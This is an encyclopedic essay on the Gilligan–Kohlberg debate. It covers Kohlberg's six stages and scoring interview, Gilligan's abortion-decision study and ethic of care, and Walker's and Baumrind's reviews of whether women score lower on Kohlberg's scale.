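# The Gilligan–Kohlberg debate and moral-development tests applied to language models

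## Kohlberg's stages and the interview that scored them, 1958 to 1976

The Gilligan–Kohlberg debate is a dispute in moral psychology about what mature moral reasoning looks like. Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), an American psychologist who taught at Chicago and then at Harvard, ranked people's moral reasoning in six stages that end in universal principles of justice. From 1977 the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that his scale undervalued reasoning about care, responsibility and relationships, which she heard mostly from women. Other psychologists then spent decades testing whether women scored lower than men and whether care is a separate kind of moral reasoning. Since 2023 the dispute has also been relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because researchers now give them Kohlbergian tests and report their scores.

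### From Piaget to the Chicago interviews

Kohlberg started from the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who in 1932 distinguished two moralities in children. In *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, Snarey and Samuelson (2014) describe the earlier morality as one of obedience, in which authorities set the rules, the rules are sacred, and damage matters more than intention. The later morality is one of agreement among equals, in which intentions matter too. Piaget told children about a boy who breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another who breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Young children tend to think the first boy behaved worse.

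Piaget found that most of this change in moral thinking happens between the ages of 10 and 12. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, points out that abstract thinking only begins at about that age and keeps developing until at least 16, so moral thinking might do the same. Kohlberg therefore interviewed adolescents as well as children for his Chicago doctoral thesis, *The Development of Modes of Moral Thinking and Choice* (1958).

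Kohlberg's core sample was 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16, from middle-class and lower-class families. He went back to them about every three years. Published counts of the group differ. Kohlberg's *The Child as a Moral Philosopher* (1968) gives 75 boys, by then aged 22 to 28, while Snarey and Samuelson give 84. The main report on the follow-up, *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and colleagues, 1983), covers 58 of them over 20 years.

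The interview consisted of hypothetical dilemmas, one of which became famous. In it, a woman in a European town is dying of cancer, and a local druggist has discovered a form of radium that might save her. It costs him $200, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, asks everyone he knows for a loan but raises only about half the price. The druggist wants to profit from his discovery, so he refuses to sell for less or let Heinz pay the rest later. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The interviewer asked whether he should have done so.

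Kohlberg's *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971) cited a national survey in which 75 percent of American adults said it was wrong for Heinz to steal the drug, though most of them said they might do it themselves. Kohlberg determined a person's stage from the reasons they gave, regardless of whether they approved of the theft. The interviewer kept asking for those reasons, with questions such as whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him.

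### The six stages

Kohlberg sorted the reasons into three levels of two stages each. At the preconventional level, a child sees rules as external and backed by power and consequences. At the conventional level, people identify with the expectations of their family, group or nation and want to uphold them. At the postconventional level, they judge those expectations by principles that would hold regardless of who believed in them. The replies about Heinz below come from Crain's account.

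- Stage 1, punishment and obedience. Right means obeying authority and staying out of trouble. Heinz should not steal because "it's against the law" and he will go to jail. A child can also approve of the theft at this stage, for instance because Heinz asked first, took nothing big and so won't get punished.
- Stage 2, self-interest and exchange. People have different interests, and right means serving one's own, if need be through a fair deal. Heinz should steal because his wife may return the favour some day. Or he shouldn't, because he might get more years in prison than he could stand.
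- Stage 3, good relationships and approval. Right means having good motives and living up to what people close to you expect. Heinz should steal because a good husband does not sit back and watch his wife die.
- Stage 4, social order. Right means doing one's duty and upholding the law so that society keeps working. Heinz meant well, but if everyone broke the law whenever he had a good reason, the result would be chaos.
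- Stage 5, social contract and individual rights. Laws are agreements that people may change by democratic means, and some rights come before any law. Heinz should steal because life matters more than property, and the judge should punish him only lightly.
- Stage 6, universal ethical principles. Right means following principles of justice that give equal respect to everyone. Heinz should steal because all three people would agree to it if none of them knew whether he would turn out to be the husband, the druggist or the dying wife. Even the druggist would not risk ending up as the wife in a world that put property above life.

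Kohlberg took the reasoning at stage 6 from the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. Rawls had proposed that fair rules are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

A scorer who listened for vocabulary alone would place many people at the wrong stage, because people at different stages can use the same words. A stage 1 child and a stage 4 adult both say that stealing is against the law, but only the adult can explain what laws are for. People at stage 4 also speak of a right to life, but they mean a right granted by their religion or society. People at stage 5 try to work out what any society ought to protect.

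### Order, adequacy and the causes of progress

Kohlberg turned this way of sorting answers into a theory by claiming that everyone who develops passes through the stages in the same order, without skipping any or going back, and that each stage is a better way of thinking about moral problems than the one before.

Kohlberg liked to illustrate the order of his stages with the views of two boys he studied, Tommy and Richard, on the value of life. At ten, Tommy would save many unimportant people rather than one important person, because the many people together own more furniture. Kohlberg put this at stage 1 because Tommy confused the worth of people with the worth of their property. At thirteen, Tommy discussed whether a doctor should end the life of a woman in terrible pain, and worried that her husband would find her harder to replace than a pet (stage 2). At sixteen, he talked about what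 a human being means to a family (stage 3). Richard, who developed faster, said at sixteen that life comes from God and is sacred (stage 4). At twenty, he appealed to rights that go with being human (stage 5), and at twenty-four he held that a human life comes before any other moral or legal value, whether or not anyone values it (stage 6).

Two cases that Kohlberg picked himself prove little, and the early follow-up data did not always fit a fixed order of stages. In studies that Kohlberg and Kramer published in 1969 and Holstein in 1973, some teenagers seemed to skip a stage and others slid back. Kohlberg responded by rewriting his scoring manual, which he already thought relied too much on what people concluded and too little on how they reasoned. According to Crain, he and his colleagues built the new manual from the interviews of seven of the original boys and then applied it to 51 others.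 This time nobody skipped a stage and only about 6 percent showed signs of regression. Changing a measure after unwelcome results looks suspicious, but the team tested the new manual on boys whose answers had not shaped it, and four other longitudinal studies had similar results, though two found somewhat more regression, up to 15 percent. I think the fixed order is fairly well supported for stages 1 to 4.

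Kohlberg also tested the order of his stages abroad. In a Taiwanese village he asked boys whether a man should steal food for his starving wife, and many said yes, because a funeral costs a lot. In a nearby Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, boys said the man needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg scored both answers at stage 2 because they relied on the same calculation of the husband's interests, despite the different local details. Later reviews, as Snarey and Samuelson summarise them, found the first four stages in virtually all cultural groups, and some principled reasoning in all complex societies with elaborate school systems. Researchers studying people outside white Western groups also found genuine ethical principles that the scoring manual did not cover.

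The claim that higher stages are better needs a different kind of support, because a later view is not always a wiser one. Kohlberg argued that each stage keeps the insights of the one below and resolves conflicts that the lower one could not. Stage 3's concern for good motives works between husband and wife, but settling what strangers owe each other requires stage 4. Stage 4 offers no grounds for criticising a society that is orderly but unjust. Some psychological evidence also supported the claim. Adolescents who heard arguments from several stages understood the lower ones but disliked them, and preferred the highest they heard. This fits the theory, but does not show that the higher arguments are better, since people can prefer a worse argument.

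Kohlberg's scale relies most on philosophy at the top, where he held that there is "only one principled basis for resolving claims", namely justice or equality. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, point out that philosophers have never agreed on a single founding principle. They cite a US commission on research with human subjects whose eleven members could agree about particular cases but not about the abstract principles behind their judgments.

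Kohlberg thought that neither biological maturation nor direct teaching moves people to a higher stage. Walker (1984), in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, describes two conditions for moving up. A person must first reach the matching level of general cognitive development, and also needs practice in role-taking, or seeing a conflict from other people's positions. Family and friends provide this practice, as does taking part in a society's economic, political and legal institutions, especially with responsibility for decisions. Kohlberg tried to speed this up by having students argue with classmates one stage above them. He reported that 35 percent moved up a stage in four months, compared with 5 percent in control groups. Later attempts usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less.

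### Scoring an interview

Researchers call the procedure the Moral Judgment Interview. Trained raters match each reason a person gives to a stage, and a second rater should score a sample independently to check whether they agree. Kohlberg kept changing the scoring rules through the 1970s and 1980s. The manual was published in Colby and Kohlberg's *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987), with three interchangeable forms of the scoring system.

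Walker explains the two results that a scored interview yields. The global stage score is the stage a person uses most, plus a minor stage if the second most frequent one makes up at least 25 percent of the scored responses. The moral maturity score multiplies the percentage of reasoning at each stage by the number of the stage and adds up the products:

moral maturity score = (1 × % at stage 1) + (2 × % at stage 2) + (3 × % at stage 3) + (4 × % at stage 4) + (5 × % at stage 5)

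The moral maturity score runs from 100, for someone who reasons entirely at stage 1, to 500. A woman with 60 percent of her reasoning at stage 3 and 40 percent at stage 4 scores 180 + 160 = 340, and her global stage is 3 with 4 as the minor stage. A man with 20 percent at stage 2, 20 percent at stage 3 and 60 percent at stage 4 also scores 340 (40 + 60 + 240), but his global stage is 4 with no minor stage. The score is useful for comparing group averages, but it hides such differences and counts every step between stages as equally large.

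In 1976 Kohlberg called this way of scoring the interview "relatively error-free". Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) were less sure in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, because people are often poor at explaining how they reached a judgment, and interviewees get credit only for what they can put into words. This concern was one motive for the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate and rank ready-made considerations.

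Few people score high on the interview. In 1971 Kohlberg placed most American adults at stages 3 and 4. The revised manual made the upper stages harder to reach. Under it, stage 4 became dominant in the Chicago group only when the men were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties and never became common. Crain reports that adults beyond stage 3 are rare in isolated villages in many countries.

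Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the scoring because he and other researchers could not find people who reasoned there consistently, and he concluded that his dilemmas did not separate it from stage 5. He kept it as a "theoretical stage" but scored every postconventional answer as stage 5, which is why the moral maturity score stops at 500. Richard's answer at twenty-four, which had been used as the model of stage 6, would count as stage 5 under that rule. The change was awkward for the theory because, as Rest and colleagues note, Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence from the viewpoint of its highest stages.

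### Boys only, and relationships at stage 3

Kohlberg drew his stages from interviews with boys, and the seven people whose answers shaped the revised manual were also male. He interviewed girls in later studies. Walker, who mostly defends the theory, calls the all-male sample a real threat to its generality. Walker knew of no data showing that girls and women follow a different sequence, but nobody can tell whether the same stages would have emerged if Kohlberg had studied both sexes from the start.

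Critics could also object to the content of stage 3. In 1968 Kohlberg named it the "good-boy–good-girl" orientation and described a person who wants to please others and win their approval by being nice. The stage also included love, empathy, trust and loyalty. When Tommy based the value of a woman's life on her husband's love for her, Kohlberg objected that her life would then have no such value if she were unmarried or unloved. That criticism of Tommy's argument is fair, but it is less clear that wanting approval and feeling responsible for someone belong in the same category, or that people should outgrow both. Kohlberg also used the scheme to explain why adults in villages stay at stage 3. He argued that norms of care and empathy work well enough where everyone meets face to face, and that only the impersonal city creates a need for stage 4.

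Answers that appealed to affection could reach the upper stages. Richard's answer at twenty-four named "the principles of justice and love", and Kohlberg gave it his highest score. But Richard had made love a general principle, something owed to every human being. Someone who reasoned just as carefully about what she owed to particular people, and saw no need to generalise, could expect a moral maturity score of around 300.

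## Gilligan's critique and the interviews behind it, 1977 to 1982

Carol Gilligan (born 1936) thought that she had met people who reasoned this way, most of them women, and that Kohlberg's scale misjudged them. She taught at Harvard, where she had worked and published with Kohlberg. In 1977 she argued that such reasoning has its own structure and path to maturity.

### From the draft to abortion

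Kohlberg's interviewees judged what a man in a story should do. Gilligan wanted to know how people think when they will have to live with the result, and she began with Harvard students who faced the draft for the Vietnam War. In 1973 President Nixon ended the draft and the Supreme Court legalised abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. As Gilligan recalled in a 2014 lecture, *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"*, the study then continued with pregnant women who were considering abortion. This change left her without a group of men to compare them with.

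Gilligan and Mary Belenky, then a graduate student, interviewed 29 women in the first three months of pregnancy. The women were 15 to 33 years old and differed in race and social class. Clinics in Boston's South End, university health services and agencies such as Planned Parenthood had referred them. Gilligan remembers starting in 1973, but the archive record of her data, *Abortion Decision Study, 1975-1976*, dates the first interviews to 1975.

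In the first part of each interview, the woman discussed what she might do about the pregnancy, her reasons for and against each option, who else was involved, and how the decision affected her view of herself. In the second part, she answered three of Kohlberg's dilemmas. Twenty-one of the women chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried, and three were still undecided. About a year later, 21 of the 29 gave a second interview.

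Gilligan wrote *In a Different Voice* at her kitchen table. In *Disrupting the Story*, a 2020 address, she recounts that the student-run *Harvard Educational Review* rejected the paper with the comment "We don't know what this is". She added headings and sent it back. The editors then asked for a neutral standpoint and the passive voice, but gave in when she reminded them of the title. The paper appeared in 1977 and was reprinted in 1985.

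### The case against the scale

Gilligan began the article by describing a pattern in earlier psychologists' work. Freud had written that women show less sense of justice than men and let their feelings sway their judgment. Piaget had watched children play and found girls less interested in the fine points of rules. Kohlberg regarded stage 3 as typical of women, and several studies had placed most girls there and more boys at stage 4.

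Gilligan found it paradoxical that the traits people thought desirable in a woman also led to a stage 3 score on Kohlberg's scale. In a 1972 survey of stereotypes by Broverman and colleagues, these traits included tact, gentleness and awareness of other people's feelings. A woman who lived up to this ideal of feminine goodness would therefore count as morally immature.

Kohlberg believed that women's lives kept them at stage 3, and that they would move beyond it once they faced problems that required them to see past their own relationships. Gilligan proposed that the scale might be at fault. Kohlberg had derived his categories from males, so an answer that differed from theirs could only score as less developed.

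The all-male sample was not enough to prove this, so Gilligan also had to show that women's answers contained something Kohlberg's categories left out. She compared what people said when asked what morality meant to them. A 25-year-old man from Kohlberg's sample spoke of the right to existence and "the human being's right to do as he pleases", as long as he leaves other people's rights alone. Kohlberg placed him at stage 5, possibly moving to stage 6. A woman in her late twenties wondered whether she should buy shoes while other people had none, and described a drive to take care of her mother, of children and of the world. She did not reach the principled level on Kohlberg's dilemmas.

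Gilligan called the man's view a morality of rights and the woman's a morality of responsibility. By 1982 she was writing about a justice approach and an ethic of care. In the justice approach, a moral problem arises when people's claims conflict, and one solves it by working out which claim comes first. In the ethic of care, a problem arises when someone's need goes unanswered or when responsibilities to different people conflict, and one solves it by finding out who will be hurt and how to prevent it. People who think only of rights may leave others alone when they need help, while people who think only of responsibilities may sacrifice themselves.

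None of the women in the abortion study scored at Kohlberg's principled level on his dilemmas, although several spoke about morality in general in ways he regarded as postconventional. He took this gap as a sign that they were between levels. Gilligan thought the dilemmas put the women at a disadvantage. The women kept asking for information the stories left out, or supplied it themselves. One woman inferred that Heinz was poor and considered what prison would do to him. She saw a choice between selfishness and sacrifice, although Kohlberg had written the dilemma as a choice between property and life. Raters did not score such answers highly, because the top stages required people to rank principles.

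### From survival to a care that includes oneself

If care is a distinct way of reasoning, there should be better and worse versions of it. Gilligan looked for them in the interviews about abortion, where the words "selfish" and "responsible" recurred. She arranged what she found into three levels, with two transitions between them.

- Level 1, survival. The woman thinks about what she wants and can cope with, and other people matter only because they can affect what happens to her. One eighteen-year-old said there was no right decision to make. She didn't want the baby, and she wanted to finish school.
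- First transition, from selfishness to responsibility. A seventeen-year-old had liked the idea of a baby because she was lonely. She came to see this as selfish, since a child needs someone who is always there, and began to distinguish what she wanted to do from what she should do.
- Level 2, goodness as self-sacrifice. Being good now means looking after others and never hurting them. A 25-year-old had an abortion she did not want for the sake of her lover, his wife and his children. She told herself that she had no choice, and afterwards she blamed him.
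- Second transition, from goodness to truth. The woman asks whether she may count her own needs too, and tries to be honest about what she is doing. A 24-year-old Catholic nurse had medical and financial reasons to end her second pregnancy, but admitted that she also didn't want to be "tied down with two". She believed that abortion takes a life and refused to hide this from herself.
- Level 3, nonviolence. The rule against hurting people now protects the woman herself as well. A 25-year-old facing a second abortion concluded, "I have a responsibility to myself". She decided to leave her lover, and to do it in a way that hurt him as little as possible.

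The levels correspond to Kohlberg's preconventional, conventional and postconventional ones, and Gilligan accepted that people develop in that order. Larrabee (1993), in *An Ethic of Care*, an anthology of the debate, describes Gilligan's aim as supplementing Kohlberg's theory, not overturning it. Gilligan's main change concerned stage 3. She pointed out that its definition combines a need for approval with a wish to help, and her sequence separates the two. At level 2 a woman cares for others partly because she fears losing them, but by level 3 she can care for them without needing their approval. A scorer who treats all talk of relationships alike will miss this difference.

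The top level of Gilligan's scheme depends more on justice than the contrast between the two moralities suggests. Gilligan wrote that women reach it through an understanding of "equity and reciprocity", which leads them to see that everyone, themselves included, has an equal right to care. Kohlberg could have recognised this as a principle of justice applied to care. Gilligan thought men go through a complementary change, correcting a morality of non-interference by learning to take responsibility for other people. She thought mature people of both sexes combine the two moralities.

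### Jake and Amy

Gilligan's book, also called *In a Different Voice* (1982), made the argument famous. She based the book on three interview studies. In the first, 25 students who had taken a course on moral and political choice were interviewed as college seniors and again five years later. The second was the abortion study. The third, on rights and responsibilities, included 144 males and females at nine ages from childhood to later life.

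Jake and Amy, two bright eleven-year-olds in the same class, took part in the third study. Gilligan introduced them in the chapter *Images of Relationship* (reprinted in 2005). Amy wanted to be a scientist, and Jake preferred English to maths. An interviewer asked each of them whether Heinz should steal the drug.

Jake was sure that Heinz should steal the drug, because "a human life is worth more than money". He said the druggist could get his thousand dollars later from rich people with cancer, but Heinz could not get his wife back. Jake thought that Heinz should steal it even if he didn't love her, and that a judge would probably agree, since "laws have mistakes". He called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans".

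Amy thought Heinz should not steal the drug, but she did not think his wife should die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she said, he might go to jail, and then his wife could get sick again with nobody to bring her more. She thought he and the druggist "should really just talk it out". She also said that someone who has what another person needs to stay alive should give it to them, and that Heinz could pay later.

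The interviewer kept asking why Heinz should not steal. Amy's answers became shorter and less certain. In the end she said that stealing wasn't right, and that Heinz might not know how to give his wife the drug.

Jake's answers scored as a mixture of stages 3 and 4, and Amy's as a mixture of 2 and 3, a full stage lower. If each mixture was even, their moral maturity scores would be 350 and 250. Gilligan does not list which remark received which score, but Amy's worry about jail resembles the stage 2 replies to the Heinz dilemma, and her concern for the people the wife's death would hurt resembles stage 3. Jake's result was the more unusual one, since stage 4 became common only at later ages in Kohlberg's Chicago group.

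Gilligan thought the interviewer had misunderstood which question Amy was answering. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, but Amy assumed he should and was considering whether stealing was the best way. Jake thought the druggist was wrong to put property above life, while Amy thought he was wrong not to respond to a dying woman. She looked for a solution that would preserve everyone's relationships. Gilligan saw the central insights of an ethic of care in Amy's answers and the logic of justice in Jake's.

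Gilligan's reading is plausible but generous. Kohlberg's story rules out a loan and later payment, so Amy's proposals avoid the choice the dilemma is meant to force. A scorer could fairly ask what Heinz should do once talking has failed. But Gilligan was right that the test gives no credit for noticing that theft may be a poor way to keep someone alive.

Amy reasoned better about her own life than about the Heinz dilemma. She had seen one friend take another's book, and she worked out that keeping quiet would also be a choice, because it would leave the owner searching for the book. Jake had gone with a friend to tell the principal that someone was beating the friend up, and now he wondered whether to warn a second friend who might get into trouble unfairly. He was trying to look after both friends and keep his word. So Jake reasoned about care when the problem was his own, and Amy's rule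 about handing over a life-saving drug applied to anyone. The two children are less pure examples of justice and care than their answers about Heinz suggest.

The same chapter includes some of the few figures Gilligan offered on how men and women differ. She and Susan Pollak analysed stories that 88 men and 50 women in a psychology class had written about a set of pictures. Fifty-one percent of the men and 20 percent of the women wrote at least one violent story. The men saw danger more often in pictures of people close together, and the women in pictures of people at work. In stories about a picture of two trapeze artists, 22 percent of the women added a safety net that was not in the picture, compared with 6 percent of the men. Gilligan concluded that men tend to see danger in connection and women in separation. But her finding about women rests on about eight who wrote violent stories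 about work and three who wrote them about closeness. Stories about pictures also show little about how people would settle a moral problem.

### What she claimed about gender

In the book's introduction, Gilligan wrote that the different voice is "characterized not by gender but theme". She described its association with women as an empirical observation, not an absolute, and said she was not generalising about either sex. She also wrote that she had chosen Amy to illustrate a problem of interpretation, not sex differences. Even so, readers often took the book to say that men reason about justice and women about care.

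Gilligan made two claims of different strength. The first is that care is a distinct way of seeing moral problems, open to anyone. A single clear case is enough to make this claim worth investigating. The second is that women use this approach more often than men, which can be established only by counting how often each group uses it.

Gilligan's wording encouraged the simpler reading. In the 1977 article she set out to identify a "feminine voice" and concluded that "women impose a distinctive construction on moral problems". The book's subtitle is *Psychological Theory and Women's Development*. In 2020 she said that she had set a trap for herself by joining the idea of a different voice to the subject of women.

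### How much the interviews could show

Gilligan stated the main limits of her evidence at the end of the 1977 article. Kohlberg had studied males who answered hypothetical dilemmas about conflicting rights, and she had studied women who faced a real decision. A difference between the two groups could come from their sex or from the kind of dilemma, so she ruled out generalising in either direction and called for studies that systematically compared men and women.

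The draft study would not have fully solved this. A man considering whether to refuse military service has to think about the state, the law and his duties as a citizen, while a woman considering abortion has to think about a lover, a family and a possible child, and will probably talk about responsibility and hurt however she usually reasons. A fair comparison would have put the same questions to both sexes. The study of 144 people was better suited to this, but Gilligan's chapter on Jake and Amy uses excerpts from it and gives no figures on how many males and females reasoned in each way.

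The women in the abortion study were also an unusual group. Some came because they were torn about the decision, and others because a counsellor was worried about repeated abortions. Women who had made up their minds easily had less reason to take part. Gilligan said in 2014 that the participants "weren't a sample" and that the study was exploratory. Such a study is a reasonable way to discover a kind of reasoning, but it cannot show how common that reasoning is.

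The evidence for the order of the levels is even weaker. To show that women pass through them in sequence, Gilligan would have had to follow the same women for years, as Kohlberg had followed his boys, or at least show that older women reason at higher levels. She called her study cross-sectional, meaning that it compared different people at one time, but she sorted the women by how they talked and did not report the number or ages of the women at each level. The women she quoted at level 1 were teenagers and those at level 3 were mostly in their mid-twenties or older, which fits the sequence. But she chose the excerpts herself, and some cases fit badly. A musician in her late twenties, for example, seemed to fall back from the second transition to a concern with survival.

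The interviews may also have produced some of the development that Gilligan found. In the 2014 lecture she recalled that the women often called it selfish to do what they wanted. She began asking them, if it is good to respond to other people's needs, why "is it selfish to respond to yourself?" One woman after another said, "Good question!" A woman asks herself this question in the second transition, so at least some of the women heard it from the interviewer first. Others had talked with a counsellor, and one said those talks helped her admit that she did not want to be a mother.

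The second round of interviews gave Gilligan some evidence of change over time. In *A naturalistic study of abortion decisions*, Gilligan and Belenky (1980) reported that a gap between a woman's reasoning about hypothetical dilemmas and her reasoning about her own choice could predict how she came through the crisis and whether her thinking developed. Gilligan had written in 1977 that longitudinal studies were needed to confirm the sequence, but this one was too short to do so, because interviewing 21 women twice, a year apart, could show at most a step or two of it.

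### The complaint about missing data

In May 2000 the philosopher Christina Hoff Sommers attacked Gilligan's research in an *Atlantic Monthly* article, *The War Against Boys*. She complained that Gilligan had never released the data behind the book and that some of it was "mysteriously missing". According to a summary of the article on WMST-L, a women's studies mailing list, Sommers had asked for the data and been told it was too sensitive to release.

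Gilligan answered that Sommers had her facts wrong and that leading journals had published the findings. She cited seven articles, which *The Harvard Crimson*, Harvard's student newspaper, then checked. Three of them, a conference paper and two articles in *New Directions for Child Development*, had not gone through peer review. Gilligan and Belenky had also published their 1980 paper in *New Directions*, which its editor, William Damon, described as a place for "trying out untested ideas". Sommers said that three more did not support the book's thesis. The seventh had passed peer review, supported the thesis and described Gilligan's methods, but it came out in 1988, six years after the book.

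Some of the data did become available. The Village Voice's *Class War* reported at the time that Gilligan was giving files to the Murray Research Center at Radcliffe, but not most of the material behind the book. It also defended her right to do interpretive research, arguing that no one had objected when Freud, Piaget and Erikson did the same. The archive now holds transcripts of first interviews with 26 of the 29 women in the abortion study and of second interviews with 20 of the 21 who returned. Researchers can apply to use them.

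Gilligan had good reason to protect the confidentiality of these interviews, since the women, some of them teenagers, had talked about abortions, lovers and families. But she could have done so and still published how many women she placed at each level, and had a second rater sort the transcripts without knowing her results. Sommers's complaint is therefore strongest against the sequence of levels and the association of care with women, because readers had to trust Gilligan's choice of excerpts for both. It does little to undermine the distinction between care and justice, which other psychologists could test with their own participants.

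## Whether women scored lower: Kohlberg's answer and the dispute of 1983 to 1986

Researchers could check one of Gilligan's premises, that women scored lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, without her transcripts, because by the early 1980s dozens of researchers had given Kohlberg's interview to both sexes and reported the results.

The claim that women scored lower came from Kohlberg, who reported with Kramer in 1969 that men averaged stage 4 and women stage 3. They suggested that women had fewer opportunities for role-taking. Gilligan relied partly on a 1976 study by Constance Holstein, who argued that the scale put women at stage 3 because Kohlberg had derived it from boys. Brabeck (1983), in *Moral Judgment*, reexamined the studies Holstein cited and found little support for placing women at stage 3. One study compared mothers with sons. In another, by Haan, Smith and Block (1968), 41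 percent of the women scored at stage 3 and 39 percent at stage 4, compared with 22 and 43 percent of the men. In Holstein's own sample, fathers outscored mothers at first, but the difference was no longer significant three years later.

### What Kohlberg conceded and denied

Kohlberg at first took Gilligan's work to be about the psychology of the self, not morality. Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer (1983) gave a fuller answer in the monograph *Moral stages*, which includes a section on enlarging the psychological study of the moral domain. The philosophers Flanagan and Jackson (1987), in *Justice, Care, and Gender*, examined a 1984 version of this reply and found large concessions in it. Kohlberg admitted that he had assumed from the start that morality was a matter of rights and duties, and had written his dilemmas accordingly. He agreed that the dilemmas "do not pull for the care and response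 orientation" and that his manual did not fully assess it. He now presented his theory as an account of how justice reasoning develops, although he had usually described its stages as stages of moral development.

Kohlberg thought that only justice reasoning had "hard" stages, which everyone passes through in a fixed order without going back, and he did not accept that care had its own sequence of stages. He also declared "total disagreement" with Gilligan about sex differences on his dilemmas, though he accepted that men and women might prefer different orientations. Lower scores among women with little education or responsibility outside the home would have been consistent with his theory, which made such experience a condition for reaching the upper stages.

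Kohlberg treated care as part of the special obligations people have to family and friends, which, he wrote, "presuppose, but go beyond, the general duties of justice". On this view, a mother owes her child the fair treatment she owes everyone, and more because the child is hers. Justice is therefore necessary for good care but not sufficient. Kohlberg believed the two merge at stage 6 in the principle of treating persons as ends.

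Flanagan and Jackson doubted that justice comes first. A parent who tells a girl that her sad brother deserves a turn is teaching fairness and sensitivity together. They also noted that nobody had confirmed that stage 6 exists, so Kohlberg had no evidence that justice and care merge there. Kohlberg's view is more convincing as a claim that justice limits what people may do out of care. A father who cheats other people's children to help his own has done something wrong, however much he cares. But that limit does not show that people learn to care by first learning to be just.

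Kohlberg thus denied that his scale marked women down, but largely admitted that it left out much of the morality of care. Comparing men's and women's scores can test only whether the scale marked women down.

### Walker's count of the studies

Walker carried out this comparison in his 1984 review. He included studies that used Kohlberg's interview and examined sex differences. He left out those that covered only one sex, confounded sex with age, selected participants by their stage, or repeated data published elsewhere. He also excluded studies that used the Defining Issues Test, which does not assign people to stages and is unsuitable for children. When researchers had published enough data to compare the sexes but had not done so, he often ran the comparison himself.

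Walker divided the results into three age bands. The last two columns leave out differences that he considered doubtful or that appeared only under certain conditions.

| Age band | Studies | People | Samples | Reported differences | Clearly favouring males | Clearly favouring females |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood and early adolescence | 31 | 2,879 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Late adolescence and youth | 35 | 3,901 | 46 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
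| Adulthood | 13 | 1,223 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All ages | about 60 | 8,003 | 108 | 20 | 8 | 6 |

Walker's review covers 108 samples, though later writers have often cited that figure as the number of studies. Many studies contributed several samples, and some appear in more than one age band.

When children's scores differed, girls were usually ahead. In Turiel's 1976 study, girls aged 12 to 14 had an average moral maturity score of 308 and boys 279. Biaggio found girls 40 points ahead in Brazil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* still states that Kohlberg found girls scored significantly lower than boys, which is the opposite of the pattern in Walker's table.

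Among older adolescents and students, the few clear differences mostly favoured males. Bar-Yam, Kohlberg and Naame (1980) compared four groups of Israeli secondary-school students. Boys scored higher than girls among Muslim Arabs (296 to 249) and among disadvantaged immigrants sent to live on kibbutzim (376 to 350), but not among Christian Arabs or students born on a kibbutz. Walker noted that women in the two communities where boys scored higher had traditionally had low status and little say in decisions. This fits Kohlberg's view that responsibility promotes development, though four small groups are not enough to establish it.

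All four adult differences favoured men, and Walker attributed them to education and work. In Holstein's study the fathers averaged 409 and the mothers 366, but nearly all the fathers had business, managerial or professional careers and only 6 percent of the mothers had jobs. Parikh (1980) found a similar gap in India, 326 to 280, between self-employed professional men and wives who were mostly housewives. The other two came from a study by Haan, Langer and Kohlberg (1976). The older women were mostly housewives, but Walker had no information about the younger women's occupations, so his explanation is weaker for them. When men and women had similar education and jobs, as in Weisbroth's study of doctoral students and university and hospital staff, their scores did not differ significantly.

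Even the studies that found sex differences did not show women staying at stage 3 while men advanced. Stage 4 was the most common stage for both sexes in Holstein's study and in the older group of Haan and colleagues, and stage 3 was the most common for both in Parikh's study. Lumen Learning's teaching text *Modern View of Moral Development* still states that women tend to fall into lower stages than men because of their compassion.

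Walker also combined the results statistically, using the Stouffer method. For each sample he took the probability of a result at least that favourable to males if the sexes did not differ, and converted it into a standard score, Z. He then added up the scores and divided by the square root of the number of samples, k:

combined Z = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / √k

The combined Z was 0.73 in favour of males, well short of significance (p = 0.23). Many researchers had reported only that they found no significant difference. Walker gave these samples a Z of 0, which pulls the combined Z towards zero. For example, four samples with a Z of 2 combine to 8/√4 = 4, but adding twelve samples with a Z of 0 reduces this to 8/√16 = 2. Walker acknowledged that his assumption could distort the result, but he thought the review still overstated sex differences, since researchers who find none are less likely to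 report it.

### Baumrind's objections

Diana Baumrind, a developmental psychologist, had supplied data for one of the largest samples in Walker's review, and Walker counted that sample as showing no sex difference. In *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning* (1986), she replied that he had missed a difference because of his method.

One of Baumrind's objections was that Walker had mixed children with adults. She was right about this. Gilligan's complaint concerned the highest levels people reach, and girls' early lead could reflect their faster general development. When Walker combined the samples into a single Z score, the girls' lead partly cancelled the men's lead among adults. Walker found four significant differences in the 21 adult samples, all favouring men. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one, and it would be as likely to favour women as men.

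Many adult samples were also too small to detect anything but a large sex difference. Twelve of the 21 had 30 people or fewer, and none of those twelve showed a difference. Four of the nine larger samples did. A study of eight men and eight women can reliably detect only a gap of about one and a half standard deviations or more, which is far larger than anyone expected.

Baumrind then reanalysed her own data on 158 mothers and 145 fathers of nine-year-olds in the San Francisco Bay area. The parents were white, middle-class and well educated. About a tenth of each sex scored at stage 3, so the women were not concentrated there. But more mothers than fathers scored at stage 4 (33 percent against 23 percent), and fewer scored at stages 5 or 6 (51 percent against 65 percent). On average the fathers were about a quarter of a stage ahead, an effect size (d, the difference between averages divided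 by the standard deviation) of roughly 0.27, which researchers would call small.

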